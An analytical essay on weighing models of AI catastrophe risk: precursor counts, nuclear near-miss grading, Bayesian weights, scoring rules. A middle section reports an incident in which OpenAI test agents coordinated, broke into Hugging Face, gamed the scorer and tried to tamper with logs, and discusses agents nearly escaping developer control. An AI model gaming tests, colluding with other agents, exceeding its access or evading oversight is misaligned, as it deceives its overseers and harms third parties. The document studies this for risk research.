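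Precursor counts can strongly favour one model over another without changing the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose one model expects 10 precursors a year, each with a 0.002 probability of escalating, and a rival expects 2 a year, each with a 0.01 probability. If 10 occur in a year, the count favours the first model by more than 3,000 to 1, but both models expect one catastrophe every 50 years on average.

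Very small escalation probabilities are the hardest to tell apart. It takes 60 precursors without an escalation to favor a probability of 0.001 over 0.05 at odds of 20 to 1, and about 3,300 to favor 0.0001 over 0.001 at the same odds.

None of the 44 incidents on METR's list became a catastrophe. That would favour Robust over Fragile by about 9 to 1 if each incident had been an independent chance of escalation, but the incidents fail that condition in several ways.

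Many of the 44 incidents had almost no chance of escalating. METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. In some, agents came close to what they would need to start running outside their developers' control, but continuing to do so despite a determined effort to shut them down appears well beyond their observed abilities. An incident that could not have escalated is no evidence about the escalation rate among those that could. Only five involved steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. If only those five could have escalated, the Bayes factor drops to 1.3.

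The incidents also share causes. The 21 that METR took from Anthropic's system cards involve just three AI models: 13 come from Mythos Preview, 7 from Opus 4.7 and 1 from Opus 4.6. Whatever stopped one Mythos Preview incident from going further may well have stopped the other twelve. If we count the 21 incidents as separate chances, they favour Robust by 2.9 to 1, but if we count one chance per AI model, they favour it by only 1.2 to 1. Because the list is partly hand-picked, the true number of chances could be lower than 44 or far higher.

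### How nuclear regulators grade near misses

A better approach would give each precursor its own escalation probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactors for more than four decades. According to Jackson and colleagues, its 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Event trees trace the possible outcomes of an initial fault. A review of the study led the NRC to examine operating experience too, and the Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme's first major report to 1982. Travers (1999), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, gives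 the programme's main aim as identifying, documenting and ranking the events most likely to have led to core damage.

The programme calculates one of two numbers. When something has gone wrong at a plant, analysts treat what happened as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage then requires two backup generators to fail, each with a 1 in 50 chance, and the crew to restore power too slowly, with a 1 in 10 chance. If these failures are independent, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 in 100,000. If one generator actually failed that day, its 0.02 becomes 1 and the result rises to 2 in 1,000.

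The second number covers equipment that was broken while nothing else went wrong. Say a generator was out of service for 90 days at a plant that loses outside power once in 20 years on average. The chance of losing outside power during those 90 days was about 1.2%, and having the generator out of service raised the chance that such a loss would lead to core damage from 0.00004 to 0.002. The increase in core damage probability is therefore about 2.4 in 100,000.

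Analysts first discard the least serious reports, such as a component failure that left the backups intact according to the NRC's screening rules. Broken equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. An event counts if the probability of core damage was at least one in a million, or at least the plant's own figure for an unrecoverable loss of its normal means of removing heat while all safety equipment works, whichever is higher. Precursors at 1 in 1,000 or more are "significant", and around 2000 the NRC aimed to have no more than one a year.

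Very few events pass the one-in-a-million threshold. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 262 that did among 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of those 262, 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000, or about 0.7 a year, and three exceeded 1 in 10, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists six precursors for 2018.

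In its review of the 1997 results, the NRC (1998) used a sum of such probabilities as a yearly index and compared it with the core damage frequencies in studies of individual plants. The sum would be the expected number of core damage accidents from that year's precursors if every probability were right and no two precursors overlapped, but neither assumption is safe.

Overlaps are common. The NRC's list for 2024 includes one failed diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant twice, once for each reactor. A generator fault and a power cut during that fault can also be counted separately, although the probability assigned to the fault already includes the chance of a power cut. A few events also dominate the total. If each of the 262 precursors from 1969 to 2005 takes the lowest value in its tenfold band, the total is 0.36, of which three events contribute 0.30. A yearly index therefore mostly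 reflects whether one of these rare, severe events occurred that year.

The more serious objection is that the conditional probabilities come from models of the plants. If a model leaves out some route to core damage, the sum will leave it out too, and the comparison won't reveal the omission. This would defeat the method for AI. Robust would assign 0.001 to each precursor and Fragile 0.05, so each sum would only reflect the assumption that went into it. For most safeguards, AI modellers have nothing comparable to the failure data that nuclear analysts have for pumps and generators. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the classical method assumes people can list in advance the ways a system might fail.

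One of the secondary aims the NRC lists for the programme transfers better, namely a partial check on the accident scenarios that risk models predict will dominate. If precursors keep occurring along a route rated as unimportant in a model, something is wrong with the model, regardless of the sum.

How far a precursor got can be much stronger evidence than the fact that it stopped. Suppose escalation requires three safeguards to fail one after another. If each fails 10% of the time, the escalation probability is 0.001, as in Robust, and if each fails 37% of the time, it is 0.05, as in Fragile. A precursor in which two safeguards fail and the third holds has a probability of 0.009 under Robust and 0.086 under Fragile. It is therefore nearly 10 times as likely under Fragile, which outweighs the evidence for Robust from 44 independent precursors known only not to have escalated. This extra weight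 shrinks if the safeguards share a weakness, because the second failure is then less surprising under Robust. It disappears if people choose which safeguards to count only after seeing which ones failed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented AI precursor so far. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their underlying ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in a sealed environment. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Because their actions had one cause and they shared one message board, the incident counts as a single precursor.

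Three kinds of catastrophe model would have made different predictions. In a misuse model, people use AI to do harm. In a model of deliberate power-seeking, AI agents want control for their own purposes. In a model of test gaming, training has taught agents to get a high score by whatever means work.

| | Misuse | Power-seeking | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A person with harmful aims | The agents | The agents |
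| Likeliest setting | Wherever attackers can get access | Wherever agents could gain lasting control | Tests, especially with tasks that look impossible |
| Choice of target | Money, secrets or disruption | Computing power, credentials, weak oversight | Whatever bears on the score |
| Once the score is safe | Makes no difference | Agents keep and extend their access | Agents stop |

The evidence on motive comes mostly from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They report that many agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Early reports had instead said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same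 title, writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face became part of the agents' research into exploiting the scoring.

This is close to what a test-gaming model would predict, and other incidents disclosed that summer fit the same pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reviews three sets of them, involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and concludes that the agents were focused on completing the task, or appearing to, rather than on any broader goal. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that all of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability.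 The test setting is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because developers also switch safeguards off during tests and people look for problems afterwards.

The misuse model loses very little weight, because no outsider directed the agents and the incident therefore falls outside what the model covers. If anything, the incident should raise estimates of misuse risk, because it showed that AI systems can carry out a long intrusion against a real company, and a criminal with access to such systems could use the same skills.

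Much of what the agents did does not help distinguish test gaming from power-seeking. They acquired credentials, recruited one another, divided up the work and tried to hide what they were doing. A power-seeking agent would do all of this, but so would an agent that wanted only a high score and had found that access and allies helped. The two models differ in the purpose behind the behaviour, and the evidence about purpose comes largely from the agents' own written reasoning.

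That evidence is weaker than the report's 91 pages might suggest. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week, although the agents had been active for about two months. The investigators had to rely on AI tools to read the material, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

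Suppose, for illustration, that investigators would report a scoring motive 90% of the time if the agents were gaming the test and 30% of the time if they were seeking power. A report of a scoring motive would then favour test gaming by a Bayes factor of 3. If credulous analysis raised the 30% to 60%, the factor would fall to 1.5.

Different versions of the power-seeking model also predict different incident records. If Bostrom is right that a badly motivated AI would bide its time, we should not expect a conspicuous, clumsy attack from it. In Goertzel's version, such an AI gives itself away early, so a motive that clearly went beyond the test would have strongly supported that version. The motive that investigators reported is some evidence against Goertzel's version but very little against Bostrom's, because patient agents would look like agents with no such plans until they acted.

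Favouring test gaming as the explanation doesn't make a catastrophe less likely either. Mother Jones reports that Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at a US government centre that tests AI, expects developers to train ever more powerful systems that take unintended actions in order to succeed at their tasks. On this view, an agent could cause a catastrophe without wanting power for its own sake. Someone more optimistic can point out that in all the incidents the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, it found that some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Developers could change all three. Both sides can accept the finding about motive and still disagree about the escalation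 probability by a factor of 50, the same factor by which Robust and Fragile differ.

### Predictions made after the event

*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (TheZvi, 2026), a blog post written three days after the investigators published, said the incident was even more "exactly what has been predicted" than its author had thought possible. But Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Both had worried about AI takeover for years. They could reach opposite verdicts because a general warning that agents will one day escape and cooperate gives no probability for 700 of them attacking a particular kind of company in a particular summer to fool a scorer.

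Before July 2026, a modeller might have thought of eight kinds of serious incident and considered them equally likely to come first. The kind that then happened had a probability of 1 in 8. Afterwards, the modeller may remember only that kind and credit the model with a probability near 1. If the rival model's probability isn't raised in the same way, this error multiplies the Bayes factor between them by about eight, a larger factor than four years without a catastrophe contribute to the comparison of Low with High. Anyone who draws up a table of what three models would have predicted, knowing what the investigators found, risks the same error.

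The obvious remedy is to register predictions in advance, but the modeller has to specify who will classify the incidents as well as a date and a number. A forecast scored against METR's list in the week of the news would have missed the break-in, because METR had not yet added it. The modeller also has to decide beforehand whether 700 cooperating agents count as one precursor or many, and how to treat an incident if investigators revise the motive, as they did here between July and August.

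Older writings can help a little. Someone could collect descriptions, written before the incident, of what power-seeking or test-gaming agents would do, and ask people who don't know about the incident to turn them into probabilities. This would be better than relying on memory, but it is now hard to find people who understand the models and haven't heard of the incident.

Modellers are right to revise their work because of the Hugging Face incident, which is good evidence that the precursor rate is higher than many of them assumed. But once they have used the incident to set that rate, they cannot also count it as a successful prediction. They must weight the revised model by how well it predicts incidents that occur after the revision.

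## Bayesian weights from a short record

The formula for Bayesian model averaging is

new weight = (prior weight × likelihood) / (sum of prior weight × likelihood over all models)

In the three-model example, four years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.92 under Low, 0.67 under Middle and 0.14 under High. The prior weights are equal, so the new weights are these probabilities divided by their sum, 1.73. The same calculation works for records that contain catastrophes.

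| Catastrophes in four years | Weight on Low | Weight on Middle | Weight on High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

High's weight is more than five times as large after one catastrophe as after none. If investigators disagreed about whether AI played a part in a disaster, the weights would depend heavily on whose view the modeller accepted.

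Yao (2019) explains in *Bayesian Aggregation* that Bayesian weighting is optimal on average if one of the listed models is exactly right and the priors are right too. Yao thinks either condition is nearly impossible to meet in practice. A short record causes problems even when both conditions hold.

### How long the record has to be

Suppose models A and B expect rA and rB catastrophes a year. After t quiet years, the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of

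e^((rB − rA) × t)

and each catastrophe multiplies the same odds by rA / rB. The number of catastrophes and the length of the record are all that matter. Their timing makes no difference as long as the rates are constant.

Low and Middle differ by 0.08 catastrophes a year, so a quiet year improves Low's odds over Middle by about 8%. Low needs about 29 quiet years to reach a Bayes factor of 10 over Middle, but less than five to reach it over High. One catastrophe would multiply Middle's odds over Low by 5, and it would take another 20 quiet years to undo that. Middle and High tie in the second row of the table because the catastrophe favours High by a factor of 5 and the four years favour Middle by a factor of 4.95.

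The waiting time depends on the difference between the rates, not their ratio. Rates of 0.001 and 0.005 catastrophes a year differ by the same factor of five as Low and Middle, but separating them by a Bayes factor of 10 takes 576 years without a catastrophe. The record is therefore almost no help in distinguishing one very low rate from another.

Software engineers face the same problem when they try to show by testing that a program almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing. If the engineers had no prior view of its failure rate, there is only about an even chance that it will run for as long again. Treating every rate as equally likely at the start gives a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) for t more years without failure after t₀ such years, which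 is one half when t equals t₀. On that reasoning, four years without an AI catastrophe would justify only 50% confidence in four more. The weights of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08 give 76%, and the extra 26 points come from starting with three particular models, two of which have fairly low rates.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined how reliable aircraft need to be. A common target is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would rarely all fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody could show by testing that the versions fail independently at such low rates, so the argument still depended on evidence that was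 impractical to collect.

AI companies run so many copies of their models that they can measure the rate of quite rare failures per hour of use. This helps much less with estimating the yearly rate of catastrophe for the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

Researchers in software reliability later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require a full prior. Assessors state only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no more than 0.02 a year, and then calculate the answer under the least favourable prior that fits it. For the claim that the rate is at most 0.1, that prior puts 90% on exactly 0.02 and 10% just above 0.1, which in effect compares Low with Middle. Four quiet years raise the confidence they can guarantee from 90% to 92.5%, and 29 quiet years raise it to 99%. For the claim that the rate is at most 0.02, the guaranteed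 confidence stays at 90% however many quiet years pass, because the other 10% could lie just above 0.02, and quiet years barely distinguish such a rate from 0.02 itself. The method separates what the record contributed from what the assessors assumed, though it may seem too pessimistic.

### Models that are vague about the rate

So far each model has had a single fixed rate. Real modellers are less sure, and Middle's builder might prefer to say that the rate is probably somewhere around 0.1. A common way to express this is a gamma distribution, which spreads probability over all positive rates. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / b. If a model's rate follows a gamma distribution, the probability of t quiet years is

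(b / (b + t))^a

Gamma(1, 10) and Gamma(0.1, 1) both have a mean of 0.1, but the second is much vaguer.

| Version of Middle | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of exactly one catastrophe | Mean rate after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Gamma(0.1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A quiet record therefore penalises a vague model less than a precise one with the same mean. This happens because more than half of the probability in Gamma(0.1, 1) lies below 0.001, or one catastrophe in a thousand years, while a small chance of very high rates brings the mean up to 0.1. The model's builder may have meant only to admit ignorance, but has in fact assumed that catastrophes are probably very rare.

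Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, describe the same problem for the Beta distribution, which statisticians use for probabilities. When they fixed the mean at 0.001 and tried to make the distribution less informative, it spread out only a little. Most of its mass moved towards zero, leaving the mean far out in the tail. They recommend choosing a target value and a spread, then using whichever distribution with that spread has the highest density at the target. A simpler precaution for catastrophe models is to look at the median as well as the mean. For Gamma(0.1, 1) the median is about one catastrophe in 1,700 years, which Middle's builder would presumably reject.

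Low reaches a Bayes factor of 10 after 29 quiet years only if Middle's rate is fixed at 0.1. If Middle's rate has a Gamma(1, 10) prior instead, Low's advantage peaks at 2.2 to 1 after 40 quiet years and then declines. With a Gamma(0.1, 1) prior, it peaks at 1.08 to 1 after four years, and Middle is ahead after about 13. Each quiet year lowers Middle's mean rate, which under the second prior reaches Low's 0.02 after four years and keeps falling. A large weight on Middle then no longer implies a rate near 0.1, so anyone who publishes the weights should publish the updated rates beside them.

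In other statistical problems, vagueness usually lowers a model's weight. Yao gives an example in which all the observations are close to zero and a model allows their average to lie anywhere in a wide range. Making that range 10 or 100 times wider divides the model's weight by roughly 10 or 100, but barely changes the estimate of the average. The extra width there covers values that the data rule out. In Gamma(0.1, 1), by contrast, the extra probability goes to rates near zero, which fit a quiet record perfectly. In both cases, a detail that the modeller may have chosen for convenience has a large effect on the weight.

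### Starting weights and near-duplicates

When the record is short, a model's final weight still depends heavily on its prior weight. For example, three people might each begin with 90% on one model and 5% on each of the other two.

| Favourite model | Initial weight | After four quiet years | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Middle | 90% | 92% | 89% |
| High | 90% | 60% | 9% |

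Ten years without an incident would nearly settle the argument with someone who favors the High model. Someone who favors Middle would hardly change their view, because Middle would lose only a little weight to Low and regain most of it from High. Publishing the result for several sets of prior weights shows which disagreements the record can settle, and is more honest than defending one set.

Equal prior weights look neutral, but like a plain average they favour whoever submits the most models. Suppose that High's supporters submit three versions of their model with slightly different wording and the same rate. There are now five models with a prior weight of 0.2 each, and after four quiet years the three versions of High hold 20% of the weight between them instead of 8%. The combined rate rises from 0.09 to 0.14 catastrophes a year, although nobody has learned anything. Yao warns that model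 averaging often performs disastrously when the list contains many similar weak models. (Stacking, in his account, is immune to duplicates.)

Climate scientists have the same problem, since many of their models share code. Knutti, Sanderson and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, reward a model for matching observations and reduce its weight if it resembles others. In outline,

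weight ∝ fit to observations / (1 + sum of similarities to the other models)

where similarity runs from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones. Three identical versions of High would each have their weight divided by 3, which restores the original 8%.

It is hard to decide which models count as similar. A climate model produces detailed maps of temperature and rainfall, and if two models make the same odd errors in the same places, they probably share code. A catastrophe model may produce only one number, which two teams can reach by different methods. If one team derives a rate of 0.1 from attack data and another derives it from a fault tree, penalising them for agreeing would throw away support for that rate. For AI it seems better to compare the models' inputs. The nine cyber models would then count as very similar because they share benchmarks, whatever numbers they produced.

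Agreement among language models is an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers, which Julian Kauk collected in November 2026. The models answered the same question as the AI researchers. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Such close agreement would be impressive if it came from 241 separate experts.

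Kauk suggests that the language models' answers echo their training data, including published polls of experts, as well as choices that developers made in aligning the models. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Anyone who set prior weights from both the researchers' answers and the language models' answers would then count some of the same opinions twice.

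Correlation reduces the value of a large sample very quickly. If n equally uncertain answers have a correlation of c with one another, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent answers. With c at 0.1, the 241 answers are worth about ten. With c at 0.5 they are worth two. Nobody knows the true correlation between the models' errors on this question, and their agreement can't reveal it, because models that are all right and models that all copied the same mistake would agree equally well.

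More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that simple copying doesn't obviously explain. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk raises the possibility that capable systems have some information about their own abilities, but stresses that his data do not show this. He proposes testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does this, the 241 answers seem to deserve little or no weight beyond that of the human opinions behind them.

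Even an independent estimate of 10% would be awkward to use here because the question had no deadline. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years corresponds to a rate of about 0.01 a year, while the same chance within a century corresponds to about 0.001.

### Catastrophes that no model covers

Model averaging can only move weight between models that somebody has written. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known to God alone. Analysts who rely on past events miss the second and third classes. Carpenter and colleagues link this to what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

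They propose to shrink the third class deliberately. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost, the agency publishes the results, and the process repeats. There is a precedent in US terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Nothing like this has ever happened, but the story is precise enough for an underwriter to estimate the losses.

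Carpenter and colleagues then add the expected losses from imagined events to those from observed ones. Relative to this total, an analyst who would have thought of an imagined risk only 30% of the time, for example, underestimates its expected loss by 70% on average. The comparison somewhat favors speculation because it allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero. No catastrophe has occurred that could test this assumption. The total also omits the third class. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined.

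An analyst could reserve some weight for models that nobody has written, but updating that weight requires a probability for the record under "none of the above". Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that even if someone could calculate this probability, including it would generally change the results substantially.

In the three-model example, suppose the reserve for unwritten models has a prior weight of 0.1, with the rest split equally between Low, Middle and High. If the unwritten models resemble High, four quiet years cut the reserve to 0.03. If they instead describe a danger that only future systems will make possible, four quiet years were certain, and the reserve grows to 0.16. If that danger would cause a catastrophe every two years once it arrived, the combined rate from then on would be 0.16 a year instead of 0.09. The record can't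 show which version of the reserve is right, because it would look the same whether the danger doesn't exist or hasn't started yet.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check a fitted model by simulating records from it and seeing whether the real record resembles them. A model can fail this test even when no better one is available. In their own research on American voting, their first model assumed that income affected votes equally in every state, but graphs of the data against the model showed that it did not fit. They switched to a more flexible model without calculating the probability that either was true, and found that the gap between how rich and poor people voted was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

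Weights can hide the fact that every model in the comparison is badly wrong. Suppose three models with equal prior weights predict 8, 9 and 10 serious containment failures in a year, and 25 occur. Model averaging gives the third model 82% of the weight. But if its prediction of 10 were right, a count of 25 or more would occur about once in 20,000 years, so it is sensible to conclude that all three models are badly wrong.

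Checks like this need data that could show that a model fits poorly. Four years without a catastrophe can show little, since such a record has a 14% chance even under High. Precursor counts provide more opportunities to detect a poor fit, which is another reason for modellers to predict them.

### Why the weights become overconfident

If all the models are wrong, more data can make the weights less trustworthy for a long time. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin. One model puts the probability of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. They are equally wrong, so a sensible method would presumably leave the weights near one half. Yet in 1,000 tosses, chance usually produces enough extra heads or tails to put more than 99% of the weight on one model. Yang and Zhu calculate that this happens in 73% of such experiments. With a million tosses,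 the figure is above 99%.

Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Over n tosses, the typical surplus of heads or tails grows with the square root of n. The surplus shrinks as a fraction of the tosses, but the odds depend on its absolute size.

Bayesian weighting eventually favors the less wrong of two models, but this can take a lot of data. Yang and Zhu compared two models of a fair coin, one that put the probability of heads at 0.42 and one that put it at 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model, 0.6, still received more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of experiments. The chance of such a mistake stayed above 1% for any number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The problem did not arise when both models erred in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

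They were mainly interested in evolutionary trees, for which Bayesian methods very often report near-certainty. They simulated DNA from a known tree and analysed it with a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes. With sequences of 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received more than 99% of the weight in 16.6% of the simulations.

With ten thousand data points, Bayesian weighting can put nearly all the weight on one of two models that are about equally wrong. There have been no AI catastrophes, but precursors are common enough for the same thing to happen within a few years. Suppose that the true rate is 10 precursors a year and that two rival models predict 7 and 14, which makes them about equally wrong. Over four years, the chance that one of them ends up with more than 99% of the weight is about 27%. Which one does depends on luck. The expected count is 40, but a count of 33 or fewer would favor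 the first model that strongly, and a count of 48 or more would favor the second.

Clustering makes this worse. If precursors come in groups of five with a common cause, with an average of two groups a year, the expected count is still 40, but the actual count varies much more. The chance of putting more than 99% of the weight on one of the two wrong models rises to 60%.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in published research. An influential study of the US economy had compared nine models and given one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to see what slightly different histories would have produced. Some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but not always the same one, and five different models came first at least once. The economists had kept using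 their original model, which had a probability of 0.01. In a second case, 25 people had listened to speech in a brain scanner, and the published analysis had expressed certainty about which brain region received the sound first. Some resamples conclusively supported a different region.

Oelrich and colleagues also worked out what causes the instability in linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. They calculated how much the logarithm of the Bayes factor would vary between repeated samples. If both models assume the same amount of noise, its variance is

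v × D + ½ × v² × F

Here v is the true variance of the noise divided by the variance that the models assume. D measures the distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth, and F measures the flexibility that the models do not share. A large value means that another sample could easily have favored the other model.

All three quantities are likely to be large for models of AI catastrophe. The models' predictions differ greatly, which raises D. The models rest on different mechanisms, each with its own adjustable assumptions, which raises F. Models that treat clustered incidents as independent underestimate how much counts vary, which raises v. Doubling v doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The formula is not exact for incident counts, but the clustered precursors show the effect of underestimated variation just as clearly.

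Oelrich and colleagues single out comparisons of a few widely separated models at the extremes, such as Low, Middle and High. Overconfidence is much less likely when many intermediate models fill the gaps. A modeller can easily do this for rates by including every value between 0.02 and 0.5. Filling the gap also helps with the two precursor models, because the range from 7 to 14 contains the true value of 10. But there is no obvious way to fill the gap between a misuse model and a power-seeking model, so weights on rival mechanisms remain vulnerable to overconfidence.

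Resampling is a useful test of these weights. A modeller with a list like METR's could recompute the weights on a thousand altered versions of it and see how often the same model gets the highest weight. The resampling has to keep incidents from the same AI system together. Thirteen of METR's 44 incidents came from Mythos Preview, so each altered list should include all thirteen or none of them. If removing one AI system changes which catastrophe model ranks first, a 99% weight on that model is not a good reason to believe it.

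## Scoring rules and stacking

Bayesian weighting multiplies together the probabilities that a model gave to each observation, so it can put nearly all the weight on one of two equally wrong models. Another approach is to choose the weights that make the combined forecast predict best. This requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number.

### Scoring a rare event

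The two most widely used rules for yes-or-no events are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of the event, then

log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Brier score = (1 − p)² if the event happens, p² if it does not

Higher log scores and lower Brier scores are better. The table compares forecasts of 0.001 and 0.01.

| | Forecast of 0.001 | Forecast of 0.01 | Difference |
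|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, no event | −0.001 | −0.010 | 0.009 in favour of 0.001 |
| Log score, event | −6.9 | −4.6 | 2.3 in favour of 0.01 |
| Brier score, no event | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 in favour of 0.001 |
| Brier score, event | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 in favour of 0.01 |

Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.01 on each occasion and another gives it 0.001. When no event occurs, the two forecasts score almost the same under both the log score and the Brier score. A single event outweighs about 254 quiet occasions under the log score and about 181 under the Brier score. If the event happens once in 220 occasions, the 0.01 forecast scores better in the long run under the log score, but the 0.001 forecast scores better under the Brier score. The rankings differ because the Brier score depends on the absolute distance between a forecast and the true probability, whereas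 the log score depends more on their ratio.

*Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares the Brier and log scores when the true probability is 0.001, roughly what seismologists had estimated for a large earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. A forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.002, but its log score is minus infinity the first time the event happens.

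The log score seems the better choice for catastrophe models, because a regulator cares a lot whether a probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. It also connects directly to Bayesian weights, since the difference between two models' total log scores is the logarithm of their Bayes factor. But a single event to which one model assigned almost no probability can decide the whole comparison.

### When a score favours the wrong forecast

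Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Seismologists found this out with the parimutuel gambling score, in which each forecaster stakes one unit on every possible earthquake. The stake is divided between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to the forecast, and those who bet on the actual outcome share the pot. If p̄ is the forecasters' average probability, someone who forecasts p wins

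p / p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake, (1 − p) / (1 − p̄) − 1 if there is none

Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.001 and three forecasters say 0, 0.001 and 0.005. Over 1,000 bets, the forecaster who said 0.001 can expect to win 0.5 units, the one who said 0 can expect to win 1 unit, and the one who said 0.005 can expect to lose 1.5. Nearly every bet ends without an earthquake, so the largest share of the third forecaster's losses goes to whoever bet most heavily against one.

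Serafini and colleagues prove that the gambling score is proper when exactly two forecasts compete directly, but not with three or more, when it tends to favour forecasts on the opposite side of the truth from the average of the others. It is also improper when each model plays separately against a common reference model and the winnings are compared. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues had used it this way, and described it as proper, in *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts for Italy* (2018). One of the 19 five-year models they evaluated came second on the gambling score but seventeenth on a likelihood-based score. They thought it had forecast most earthquakes well and a few very badly, which may be right, but the discrepancy is hard to interpret because the gambling score is improper when used this way.

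A proper score favours the better forecast only on average, and can favour the worse one on a particular record. Serafini and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference in scores and express no preference if it includes zero. In one of their examples, one forecast gives each of 10,000 separate locations a 0.001 probability of an event, and the other gives a third of that. They would prefer the higher forecast if there were more than 12 events and the lower one if there were fewer than 2. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the chance of more than 12 events is only about 21%, so the usual result is no preference.

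### Scoring only the disasters

Even a proper score can mislead if people apply it only after something has gone wrong, because always predicting disaster then becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and how an Italian court convicted six scientists, who were later acquitted, and an official after the L'Aquila earthquake.

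A simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger random part, shows the effect. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and an "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5 to the forecast.

| Average squared error | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

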